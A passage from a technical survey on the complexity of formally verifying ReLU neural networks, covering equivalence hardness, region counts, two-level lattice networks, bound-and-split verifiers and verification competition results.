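Checking whether the formula network is equivalent to a network that always outputs zero decides whether the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether two networks are equivalent is coNP-complete for networks with two or more hidden layers. An on/off pattern on which the difference of the two networks is a nonzero affine map certifies that they are not equivalent.

Allowing a small tolerance does not make the comparison easier in general. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether the outputs of two networks differ by at least a given amount somewhere in an input set is NP-complete. The reduction starts from a verification problem and compares the network to be verified with a copy that has an encoding of the specification added. Deciding whether two networks agree up to a tolerance is therefore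 coNP-complete.

The original proof that the search for such a difference is in NP had the same gap as the proof by Katz and colleagues. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) closes it with Sälzer and Lange's method of guessing an on/off pattern. The paper also notes that this reduction does not carry over directly to classifiers that only have to agree on the top-ranked label. For those classifiers, a violation requires some other output to be strictly larger, whereas in the original problem the difference between two outputs only has to reach the tolerance.

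Equivalence is still easy to decide for some networks with two hidden layers. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), which counts the output layer as the third, gives a polynomial-time test for "bottleneck" architectures with generic weights. Almost all choices of weights are generic, meaning they have no accidental alignments or cancellations. The formula network is not generic, since its neurons for x and −x switch along the same hyperplane. Its first hidden layer is also more than four times as wide as its input. The test does not contradict the hardness result, because one family of special networks is enough to prove hardness.

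### Which count bounds the cost

The earlier result that a verifier needs few LPs if the input set meets few regions is about activation regions, and a network with only one affine region can have many of these. In the formula network, the penalty neurons cut every coordinate axis into four intervals. They alone therefore cut the space into 4^v activation regions, and the clause neurons cut it further. For 20 variables, 4^v is about 1.1 · 10¹², even if the function has only one affine region.

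The borders between these regions disappear from the function because the second-layer neuron is off everywhere. Gegenfurtner and colleagues study this effect in generic networks with two hidden layers. If some second-layer neuron is on at a point of a first-layer hyperplane, every other generic network that computes the same function has the same hyperplane in its first layer. If no second-layer neuron is on anywhere along the hyperplane, it can be "hidden", meaning that its location cannot be determined from the function. For an unsatisfiable formula, all the first-layer hyperplanes are hidden. To establish this, a verifier has to prove that no input turns the second-layer neuron on, which amounts to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable.

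Networks with a single affine region can also be easy to verify. Wang sampled 5,000 random networks for each of several arrangements of ten neurons with seven inputs, and found that a single region was quite common in deep, narrow networks, such as those with five layers of two neurons. For random networks with L hidden layers of one neuron each, Wang proves that the expected number of regions is at most 1 + 2 · (3/4)^{L−1}, which is less than 1.01 for L = 20. Such a network has at most L + 1 activation regions, because later layers can split only the side where a neuron is on. For L = 20 that is at most 21 activation regions, which are trivial to check. So the affine count can be 1 both for this network and for the formula network, which has a trillion activation regions.

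Deciding whether a network has few activation regions is also much easier. A network has more than one if any weight in its first layer is nonzero. The neuron-by-neuron method described earlier needs at most 2kN LPs to decide whether N neurons produce more than k activation regions.

| Question | Activation regions | Affine regions, with two or more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Is there more than one? | Check for a nonzero first-layer weight | NP-complete |
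| Are there more than k, for a fixed k? | At most 2kN LPs | NP-hard |
| How many are there exactly? | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Does a small count guarantee cheap verification? | Yes | No, unless P = NP |

If the verifier stops because it has found too many activation regions, the specification may still be easy to prove. A verifier can check even the formula network without visiting every region. If the network's output is positive anywhere in the unit cube, it is positive at a corner, so for 20 variables the verifier only needs to evaluate 1,048,576 corners.

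Counting affine regions is of little use as a preliminary test. Wang's algorithm counts them by constructing the activation regions and then merging neighbouring regions that have the same affine map. By the time it finds that there is only one affine region, it has visited every activation region and could have checked the specification on each.

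## Verification cost per neuron and the size needed to represent a function

The formula network is hard to verify because its weights do not show which affine maps its output takes. A two-level lattice (TLL) network stores these maps explicitly, so Ferlez and Shoukry can verify it in polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs. They also note that a TLL network may need far more neurons than another network that computes the same function.

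### Maxima of minima

A TLL network with one output stores N different affine functions ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N and M selector sets s₁, …, s_M, each of which picks some of these functions. The output is the largest of M minima:

f(x) = max_{j = 1, …, M} min_{i in s_j} ℓᵢ(x).

The function used earlier to compare the six definitions of a region, max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)), has this form. It has three stored functions, ℓ₁ = −x₂, ℓ₂ = 0 and ℓ₃ = −x₁, and two selector sets, {1} and {2, 3}. At (2, 1) the minima are −1 and −2, so the output is −1.

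In the ReLU network version, the first layer has no ReLUs and computes the stored functions. The next layer copies the functions in each selector set into N slots, repeating some if the set has fewer than N. Small subnetworks can then compute the minima and the final maximum by pairwise comparison, since min(u, w) = u − max(0, u − w). Each comparison takes three neurons, one to compute max(0, u − w) and two to pass u through the layer as max(0, u) − max(0, −u). A network with m outputs consists of m such networks side by side.

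Unlike networks with one hidden layer, TLL networks can compute every function that ReLU networks can. A single hidden layer cannot produce the example function, which bends along the left half of the horizontal axis but not the right, because each of its neurons bends the output along an entire line.

### Two polynomial running times

Let p and q be the numbers of inequalities that define the input set P and the output set Q, and let LP(k, d) be the time needed to solve a linear program with k inequalities and d unknowns. For a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, Ferlez and Shoukry give a verifier with the worst-case running time

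q · O(m · d² · n^{d+2} / d!) · LP(n + p, d).

For a TLL network, the running time is

q · O(m^{d+2} · d · M · N^{2d+3} / d!) · LP(mN² + p, d).

Both are polynomial if the number of inputs, d, is fixed, but d appears in the exponent. For a TLL network with one output and M = N, the main factor is N⁸ with two inputs and N¹⁴ with five.

Both proofs use hyperplanes that cut the input space into cells on which the network is affine. The number of hyperplanes must be polynomial in the number of neurons, and an algorithm must be able to compute them from the weights. The verifier then enumerates the cells with Avis and Fukuda's method and solves one linear program per cell for each inequality of Q.

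With one hidden layer, the neurons' own hyperplanes are enough. For a TLL network, Ferlez and Shoukry take the hyperplanes ℓᵢ = ℓₖ for all pairs of stored functions. No two functions change places within a cell, so their order is the same throughout it. Each minimum therefore always selects the same function, and so does the maximum. In the example, the hyperplanes are the lines x₂ = 0, x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = 0, which make six cells:

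| Cell | Order of the stored functions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 < x₁ < x₂ | −x₂ < −x₁ < 0 | −x₁ |
| 0 < x₂ < x₁ | −x₁ < −x₂ < 0 | −x₂ |
| x₂ < 0 < x₁ | −x₁ < 0 < −x₂ | −x₂ |
| x₁ < 0 < x₂ | −x₂ < 0 < −x₁ | 0 |
| x₁ < x₂ < 0 | 0 < −x₂ < −x₁ | −x₂ |
| x₂ < x₁ < 0 | 0 < −x₁ < −x₂ | −x₂ |

The exponent 2d + 3 comes from the number of pairs. With m outputs there are K = mN(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes, and enumerating their cells takes on the order of d · K^{d+1}/d! LPs. Finding the selected functions in one cell takes about mM(N + 1) comparisons, whose results the verifier can look up in the cell's description. The stated bound multiplies these two counts, which makes it loose, since the verifier does the comparisons only once per cell.

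This approach does not carry over to deep networks in general. The L-fold tent map described earlier has 2L neurons and bends at 2^L − 1 points between 0 and 1. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point, so each bend needs its own hyperplane.

Ferlez and Shoukry call a verification problem "SAT" if the specification holds for all inputs in P. Most verifiers use "SAT" in the opposite sense, to mean that some input violates the specification. The annual verification competition also follows this usage, so there "UNSAT" means that the specification holds (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*).

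### The price of storing every function

Ferlez and Shoukry stress that their theorems relate the complexity of verification to a network's size, not its expressivity. On every cell, a TLL network's output equals one of its N stored functions, so N must be at least the number of different affine maps in the output, which is the number of affine regions. Ferlez and Shoukry cite the deep networks of Montúfar and colleagues, in which the number of different maps grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the size of an equivalent TLL network also grows exponentially.

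The tent map makes the numbers concrete. Applied twice, it is the following function on [0, 1]:

max(min(4x, 2 − 4x), min(4x − 2, 4 − 4x)).

Each minimum produces one tooth of the sawtooth and is negative outside it. The L-fold map has 2^{L−1} teeth with two affine functions each, which gives N = 2^L affine functions and M = 2^{L−1} minima. With one input and one output, the main factor in the TLL running time is M · N⁵ = 2^{6L−1}.

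| L | Neurons in the deep network | Stored functions N | Selector sets M | M · N⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 16 | 5.4 · 10⁸ |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 512 | 5.8 · 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 6.6 · 10³⁵ |

For L = 10, even a TLL network without repeated slots needs 512 comparisons for the minima and 511 for the maximum, which takes 3,069 neurons, compared with 20 in the deep network. The bound of 5.8 · 10¹⁷ is far too pessimistic for this function. The 1,024 stored functions form 523,776 pairs, but just under half of them (261,632) are parallel, and the rest intersect at only 1,023 different points. A verifier that removes duplicates therefore has 1,024 cells to check, a number that still doubles with every layer added to the deep network.

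The tent map is easy to verify because the interval method described earlier needs only L steps on the deep network. Converting that network to TLL form before verifying it would make the problem exponential in size.

Input dimension can also cause such growth. The function |x₁| + … + |x_d| takes 2d neurons in a single hidden layer, but it has a different affine map for each of the 2^d combinations of signs. With 20 inputs, the network needs 40 neurons, while a list of the affine maps must store 1,048,576 functions. If d and L are fixed, a network of width n has at most on the order of n^{Ld} affine maps, so N remains polynomial in n.

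Ferlez and Shoukry also mention that TLL networks have the advantage of storing a function only once, however many separate regions use it. Suppose a function of two inputs is zero except on 100 separate square bumps, arranged in a ten by ten grid. Each bump has four sloping sides and a flat top of height 1. The function then has 501 connected regions: 100 tops, 400 sides and the surrounding zero region. All the tops use the same constant function. Bumps in the same column use the same two affine functions for their left and right sides, and bumps in the same row use the same two for their other sides. A TLL network therefore stores only 42 functions, which are the constants 0 and 1, 20 for the columns and 20 for the rows. It still needs 101 selector sets, one per bump and one for the zero function.

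### Upper and lower bounds on the output

*Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) presents a faster verifier for specifications that give each output its own upper and lower limits. Such a specification can be checked one output at a time, and one kind of limit is much harder to check than the other.

The output exceeds a limit b exactly if one of the minima does, which means that all functions in some selector set exceed b at the same input. For each selector set, an LP can find the largest t for which some x in P satisfies ℓᵢ(x) ≥ t for every i in the set. The largest of these M results is the maximum output on P. If P is the square with −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1, the two LPs for the example give 1 and 0, so the output never exceeds 1. The algorithm in the paper tests feasibility instead and takes

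O(M · N · LP(N + p, d)).

This is polynomial even if the number of inputs grows.

For a lower limit a, a violation requires every minimum to be below a, so every selector set must contain a function below a. Trying every choice of one function from each set can take exponential time, since M sets of two functions allow 2^M choices. Ferlez and colleagues avoid this by enumerating the cells of the N hyperplanes ℓᵢ = a. Within a cell, the same functions are below a at every point. For the example with a = −1/2, the lines are x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/2, because the constant function 0 never equals −1/2. In the cell where both inputs exceed 1/2, −x₂ and −x₁ are below the limit. Each selector set contains one of them, so the specification fails there, for instance at (1, 1), where the output is −1.

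The running time for a lower limit is

O(M · N^{d+3} · LP(N + p, d) / d!).

The exponent is about half that of the earlier algorithm because there is one hyperplane per function instead of one per pair. For two inputs and N = 64, there are 64 lines and at most 2,081 cells. The earlier algorithm has 2,016 lines and at most 1,991,473 cells. This is fewer than the 2,033,137 cells that 2,016 lines in general position would make, because the three lines for any three stored functions meet at a point.

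The lower limit remains hard when d grows. Ferlez and Shoukry argue that the 3-SAT hardness result carries over because TLL networks can represent the same functions as the networks in its proof. That leaves a gap, since the TLL version might be exponentially larger, and a reduction has to run in polynomial time. A direct translation closes the gap. For each variable xᵢ, store the functions xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. Each clause becomes a selector set, in which 1 − xᵢ stands for "xᵢ" and xᵢ stands for "not xᵢ". For the formula (not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂), the network computes

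max(x₁, min(1 − x₁, 1 − x₂)).

A clause's minimum is below 1/2 if and only if rounding the inputs makes the clause true, and an input of exactly 1/2 cannot bring the minimum below 1/2. The output is therefore below 1/2 somewhere in the unit cube if and only if the formula is satisfiable. In this example, the output is 0 at the satisfying assignment (0, 1). A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only 2v stored functions and c selector sets.

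Checking a lower limit for a TLL network is coNP-hard, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm can do it in 2^{o(d)} time. Checking an upper limit for the same network takes polynomial time. The earlier graph networks had convex outputs, so for them the lower limit was easy to check and the upper limit was hard.

### Experiments and competition results

Ferlez and Shoukry ran their verifier on random TLL networks of eight sizes, from N = M = 8 to N = M = 64, with 20 networks of each size. When the verifier only enumerated the cells, its running time grew at almost exactly the same rate as the number of cells, and more slowly than an exponential curve fitted to the same data. This supports the claim that running time is polynomial in N, but all the networks had two inputs, so the experiment does not test how running time depends on d.

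In 2021, Ferlez and colleagues compared Fast BATLLNN with three general-purpose verifiers on 240 TLL networks, which had between 256 and 16,384 neurons. Fast BATLLNN settled all 240 specifications in 17 seconds on four processor cores. With a limit of 300 seconds per specification, nnenum settled 193, PeregriNN 186 and α,β-CROWN 153. The general-purpose tools were at a disadvantage because most could not read the TLL structure directly, so the researchers had to rewrite the networks with many zero weights, which they describe as highly sub-optimal.

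Ferlez and colleagues also varied the number of inputs from 1 to 30 with N = M = 64, and no run reached the time limit. This does not show that lower limits are easy to verify with 30 inputs, because 64 hyperplanes in general position in 30 dimensions make about 6.5 · 10¹⁸ cells, far too many to enumerate in 300 seconds. Ferlez and colleagues suspect that their random networks stop getting harder beyond a certain dimension. Some runs timed out when they used 15 inputs and increased N = M from 16 to 512.

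Ferlez later contributed TLL networks with two inputs as a benchmark for the verification competition. Müller and colleagues report that in 2022 Fast BATLLNN solved all 32 instances and was the fastest tool on each. Excluding start-up time, it took at most 0.22 seconds per instance on a machine with two virtual processors. Three general-purpose tools that used graphics processors, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet, also solved every instance. On one specification that holds, Fast BATLLNN took 0.03 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 24.6, MN-BaB 94.9 and VeriNet 595.

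Most of the benchmark's specifications have violations (21 of 32). The tool nnenum found all 21 violations but proved only one of the 11 specifications that hold.

Fast BATLLNN again received the full score for this benchmark in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), but it came last overall because it could enter no other benchmark. The TLL networks were still in use in 2026, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) does not list Fast BATLLNN among its 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is a general-purpose verifier that entered every benchmark.

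Ferlez and colleagues think the speed of TLL verification is very likely worth a loss in compactness, although they do not study how to convert a deep network to TLL form. Their measurements cannot show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile for converted networks, because every network they tested was in TLL form from the start. For the 20-fold tent map, conversion would replace 40 neurons with more than a million stored functions. Their argument is stronger for networks designed in TLL form, which need no conversion.

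### Compact representations and easy questions

The same trade-off appears in knowledge compilation, where a program translates a logical formula once into a form that makes later questions quick to answer. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares such forms by succinctness, meaning how small a representation can be, and by which questions and transformations take polynomial time.

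Two common forms of Boolean formula show why verification cost and size both matter. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of "ands", such as (a and b) or (not a and c). It is satisfiable if at least one "and" does not contradict itself, which is easy to check, but deciding whether it is always true is coNP-complete. For a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an "and" of "ors", it is easy to check whether the formula is always true, but deciding whether it is satisfiable is NP-complete. Converting from one form to the other can make the formula exponentially larger. For example, the CNF formula (a₁ or b₁) and … and (a₂₀ or b₂₀) has 20 clauses, but its shortest DNF has 2²⁰ terms.

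A TLL network resembles a DNF, with "max" for "or" and "min" for "and". Checking whether the output ever exceeds an upper limit corresponds to checking whether the DNF is satisfiable, which is easy. Checking that the output never falls below a lower limit corresponds to checking that the formula is always true. The 2^M choices that Ferlez and colleagues had to avoid correspond to the terms produced by converting between DNF and CNF.

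A representation that makes the central question easy can still make other operations hard. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) examines a form that classifies an input by the nearest of several stored points. Darwiche and Marquis require a target form to allow a polynomial-time test of whether a clause follows from the formula, and this form does. The paper still considers it a poor target, partly because fixing some of the variables is not a polynomial-time operation. Fixing inputs is easy with a TLL network, since one can substitute the values into the stored functions. However, adding two TLL networks with N functions each may produce N² different affine maps, whereas ordinary ReLU networks can be added by running them side by side.

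The same two criteria can be applied to the networks discussed so far. (With one hidden layer, the tenfold tent map needs a neuron for each of its 1,023 bends and one more to give the first piece the right slope.)

| Representation | Size for the tenfold tent map | Verification with d fixed | Verification with d growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network of unrestricted depth | 20 neurons | coNP-hard, even for d = 1 | coNP-hard |
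| One hidden layer | 1,024 neurons | Polynomial time | coNP-hard |
| TLL network | 1,024 stored functions | Polynomial time | Polynomial time for upper limits, coNP-hard for lower limits |

Anyone who claims that verification takes polynomial time therefore has to say which network's size they mean. Checking every piece of the tent map takes time polynomial in the size of its TLL network but exponential in the size of its deep network. Ferlez and Shoukry conclude from their theorems that verification is "not per se a 'hard' problem" as a function of network size. This is true of the two architectures they study when the number of inputs is fixed. It is false for deep networks in general unless P = NP, by a theorem that Froese and colleagues later proved for networks with one input.

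## What the running time of practical verifiers depends on

Most trained networks are not in TLL form, so general-purpose verifiers can't assume it. They compute bounds on every neuron and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too weak. Their running time depends mainly on how often they have to split, so it may be short for a network with a huge number of affine regions and long for one whose function has a single region.

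### Bounding and splitting

A verifier of this kind repeats three steps:

1. For every neuron, compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its argument z over the input set, one layer at a time.
2. Stop if the bounds on the output prove the specification, or if a trial run of the network turns up a violation.
3. Otherwise split the problem in two and treat each part in the same way.

A neuron is always on if l ≥ 0, always off if u ≤ 0, and undecided otherwise. The verifier can split an undecided neuron, which adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to one subproblem and z ≤ 0 to the other, or it can cut the input set in half.

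*Learning to Split* (2025) describes neuron splitting as a binary tree with the original problem at its root. The verifier does not branch on a neuron if the bounds already determine whether it is on or off. If k neurons are undetermined at the start, the tree has at most 2^k leaves, whereas a network with N neurons has up to 2^N on/off patterns.

The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic. For example, a verifier might need to prove that the network max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which computes |x|, never outputs more than 1.5 on inputs from −1 to 1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove this, although the true maximum is 1. The verifier can then split the first neuron into the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second outputs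 0, so the sum is at most 1. The case x ≤ 0 is symmetric, so one split determines which neuron is active and completes the proof.

Splitting neurons always terminates, because the network is affine once every neuron is fixed as on or off, and an LP can then complete the verification, but splitting the input set may never terminate. For example, the network max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) outputs exactly 1 for every x from 0 to 1. On a piece [a, b] of this interval, interval arithmetic gives the lower bound (a + 1) − b, which is below 1 however short the piece is. Interval arithmetic therefore never proves that the output is at least 1, although both neurons are on throughout the interval and a single LP would prove it.

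According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

### Tighter bounds

Interval arithmetic gave 2 instead of 1 because it ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. Linear bounds preserve this information. If an undecided neuron has bounds l < 0 < u, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

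These inequalities describe a triangle containing the graph of the ReLU. They give an exact upper bound of 1 for |x| without any split, by the same calculation as in the one-line proof for the path network.

Linear bounds can still be loose. On the unit square, the second neuron of Bollig's maximum network is on and the third is off, so the output is h₁ + x₂. The triangle relaxation gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This bound is 3/2 at (1, 1), but the true maximum is 1. Splitting h₁ into its on and off cases makes the bound exact, because the output is x₁ when h₁ is on and x₂ when it is off.

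An LP can compute the best triangle bound, but solving one for every neuron of a large network takes too long. CROWN instead bounds each ReLU with one straight line below it and one above it. It passes these linear expressions back through the layers to the inputs, where their maximum over a box is easy to find.

α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, builds on this method. It improves the bounds by gradient ascent, includes the constraints from earlier splits in the calculation, and adds further inequalities that cut off impossible values. All of this runs on graphics processors. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observe that the best tools seem to have converged on linear bounds combined with splitting.

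### Undecided neurons

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made the role of undecided neurons explicit. They describe each one exactly with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, these inequalities force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. A solver for mixed integer programs, which are linear programs with some whole-number variables, then searches over the values of a. Decided neurons need no such variable, so the difficulty of the search depends much more on the number of undecided neurons than on the total number of neurons.

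Tjeng and colleagues reported that their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones at finding the smallest change to an image that alters its label. They also verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) still gave roughly 100,000 ReLUs as the limit for methods based on constraint solving. No solver could check 2^{100,000} patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, so verifying networks of this size is possible only if the bounds determine whether almost every ReLU is active or inactive.

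The number of undecided neurons is related to, but not the same as, the number of activation regions in the input set P. In a network with one hidden layer and exact bounds, a neuron is undecided if its hyperplane crosses the interior of P. If k neurons have different hyperplanes of this kind, P contains at least k + 1 and at most 2^k activation regions. In deeper networks, loose bounds can also leave a neuron undecided when it never switches in P, and the verifier may then split on that neuron even though it separates no regions there.

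Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) asked whether training could reduce the number of undecided neurons without changing the architecture. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, they add the term

−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the training objective for each neuron. The product l·u is negative for an undecided neuron and positive for one whose bounds lie clearly on one side of zero. Minimising the term therefore pushes neurons towards being always on or always off. They also trained the networks to have more zero weights.

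More zero weights alone made some previously infeasible verification problems feasible. The additional term then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. The maximum number of regions depends only on the architecture, so it cannot explain this speed-up. But training also changed the functions the networks computed, so the experiment does not compare two networks that compute the same function.

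### An experiment with regions

If activation regions determined the running time, listing them first and checking them one by one would help. *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) tested this on small networks with two or three hidden layers. Its tool lists all the regions neuron by neuron, as described earlier, then checks the specification on each.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues compared their tool with standard solvers that received the whole problem at once, using two groups of networks. The first group was trained to multiply several numbers between 0.5 and 2, and the specification was a linear lower bound that the true product always satisfies. For these networks, the standard solver was a mixed integer solver with the formulation of Tjeng and colleagues. The second group was trained to detect an obstacle, meaning a white pixel, in the lower half of a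 small image. For these, the standard solver was z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas with arithmetic.

| Network | Whole problem at once | Listing and checking regions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 4 inputs, 28 neurons | 5.43 s | 13.8 s |
| Multiplication, 5 inputs, 35 neurons | 0.10 s | 398 s |
| Multiplication, 7 inputs, 24 neurons | 0.05 s | 244 s |
| Image of 5 × 5 pixels | 132 s | 24.6 s |
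| Image of 7 × 7 pixels | more than 10,000 s | 1,406 s |

From the first row to the second, the time for listing and checking regions grew by a factor of 29, while the standard solver became about 50 times faster. Part of the difference may arise because the standard solver stops at the first violation, while the other tool always finishes its list of regions. For the multiplication networks, listing the regions took most of the time. Checking them was often fast, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that one list can be reused for many specifications.

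Regions did help with the image networks, but the advantage was over z3. The experiment does not show whether it would hold against a verifier that uses good bounds.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues also trained networks to have fewer regions, with a method that pushes the borders between regions away from the training points. This reduced the number of regions by one or two orders of magnitude in certain cases, with some loss of accuracy. They conclude that it makes verification faster, but their running times are mixed. They list times with and without this training for eight multiplication networks. The total time for listing and checking regions fell in only two cases, most clearly with seven inputs (from 244 to 16.7 seconds), and rose in the other six. The standard solver became faster in four cases and slower in four. The networks in each pair were the most accurate ones of similar architecture,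 so they may differ in more than the training method.

Even so, the networks had far fewer regions than the theoretical bounds allow, as in the experiments by Hanin and Rolnick. In some of the networks, a very small number of regions contained almost 70 percent of 10,000 random inputs. A verifier could check these regions first, but this would prove nothing about the other regions.

### Results on general networks

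The annual competition measures running time on a much wider range of networks. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing. In the 2025 regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 tasks, or 95 percent. Small sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons make up 1,080 of the tasks and raise this share. Without them it is 92 percent.

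The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for selected groups of tasks from both tracks of the 2025 competition. The time limits are averages derived from the budgets in the 2026 report.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Time limit per task | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| SAT ReLU, encoded formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 101 s | 100% |
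| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 101 s | 62.5% |
| CORA, image classifiers | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 180 | 30 s | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 101 s | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet, image classifiers | 3.6 million | 200 | 101 s | 87.5% |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% |

Network size is a poor predictor of difficulty here. VGGNet16, the largest network, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled all its tasks. The comparison is not controlled, however. Some VGGNet16 specifications allow only one pixel to change, and its time limit is twelve times as long. The CIFAR-100 and transformer tasks also exclude specifications that a simple bound could prove, and transformers contain nonlinear functions other than ReLUs.

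α,β-CROWN failed to settle 124 tasks in the regular track, all of which concern image classifiers: 71 from CIFAR-100, 27 from CORA, 25 from TinyImageNet and one from a benchmark with camera movements.

The ACAS Xu networks, for which the worst-case factor n^{Ld} came to 10⁵¹, have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. When researchers first verified them, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled all 186 tasks within the limit of 116 seconds. nnenum took 1.4 seconds on the first task in the published list, where the property holds. The networks had not changed, so the improvement came from better algorithms and hardware.

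Each SAT ReLU network encodes a random 3-SAT formula with 2 to 100 variables in one hidden layer, much as in the hardness proofs. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. NeuralSAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN settled all 100 instances. PyRAT and nnenum found it harder to prove safety than to find violations. PyRAT found all 50 violations but proved only 9 of the 50 specifications that hold, while nnenum found 35 violations and also proved 9 specifications.

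These shares are meaningful only if the answers are correct. The tool NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 specifications hold, which at first gave it the best result in this group. But α,β-CROWN had found violations of 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a benchmark of 50 false specifications, NeuralSAT classified 12 as true and CORA classified 18 as true.

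The 2026 competition was larger, with 553 networks, 3,618 tasks and a total time limit of 147.5 hours. It included a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which searches for violations, computes linear bounds and stops if the bounds are inconclusive. Without splitting, it came ninth out of 13. This suggests that bounds alone settle a useful share of the tasks, although the ranking also depends on how many benchmarks each tool enters. SuperSimple entered all of them, while nnenum, which came eleventh, entered 12.

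### Functions that some network makes easy to bound

All of these results concern particular networks that somebody trained or constructed. A theoretical question connects expressivity with verification. Which functions can a network represent in such a way that a quickly computed bound on its output is exact? Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time bound can be exact on every network, because such a bound would solve the verification problem. But for a given function, it may be enough to find one network on which the bound is exact.

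*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves an approximate version for interval arithmetic. For every continuous function f on a bounded, closed set and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the set are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box.

The function |x| on [−1, 1] illustrates how this is possible. Divide the heights from 0 to 1 into K slices of height 1/K. For k from 0 to K − 1, two neurons measure how far |x| rises above the bottom of slice k:

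aₖ = max(0, x − k/K) and bₖ = max(0, −x − k/K).

A third neuron limits the contribution of the slice to 1/K. The network's output is

1 − Σₖ max(0, 1/K − aₖ − bₖ),

which equals |x| for every x from −1 to 1. On the interval from −0.65 to 0.65, the original network with two neurons has the interval bound 1.3. With ten slices, the six lowest slices contribute 0.1 each, and this is exact. The seventh contributes min(0.1, 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.1 instead of 0.05, and the rest contribute nothing. The bound is therefore 0.7. In general only one slice can be loose, so the error is at most 1/(2K), and the network needs 3K neurons.

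The error cannot disappear completely. If a ReLU network computes |x| near 0, its interval upper bound on [−t, t] is at least 2t for small t, twice the true maximum. On any interval containing 0, a neuron's upward and downward distances are how far its bounds extend above and below its value at x = 0. In the first layer, each distance on [−t, t] is the sum of the corresponding distances on [−t, 0] and [0, t]. Weighted sums of neurons preserve this relation, and so do ReLUs if t is small enough. A ReLU leaves both distances unchanged if its input is positive at x = 0, and makes both zero if its input is negative there. If its input is exactly 0 there, it keeps the upward distance and makes the downward one zero. The output's upward distance on [−t, t] is therefore the sum of those on the two halves. Each of these is at least t, because |x| is 0 at x = 0 and reaches t in both halves, so the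 upper bound on [−t, t] is at least 2t.

Constructing a network with good bounds also takes a lot of computation. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2022) extend the approximation theorem to many other activation functions, but their construction is exponentially large. They also prove that the underlying problem, approximating the range of a given network, is harder than the NP-complete problems under a standard assumption.

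Sälzer and Lange's formula network shows why the conversion must be hard. Its maximum is v/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most v/2 − 1 otherwise. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could turn any network into one whose interval bounds on the unit cube are within 1/4 of the original network's true range. Applying it to the formula network and computing the new network's upper bound would decide whether the formula is satisfiable, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. The same is true if interval bounds are replaced by any other bounds that take polynomial time to compute.

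With the triangle bound, the two-neuron network for |x| can be analyzed exactly on every interval, which no network for |x| achieves with interval arithmetic. *Expressivity of ReLU Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual bounds in this way and shows that more precise bounds allow exact analysis for a larger class of functions of one input. They can also leave exponentially more networks to choose from for the same function.

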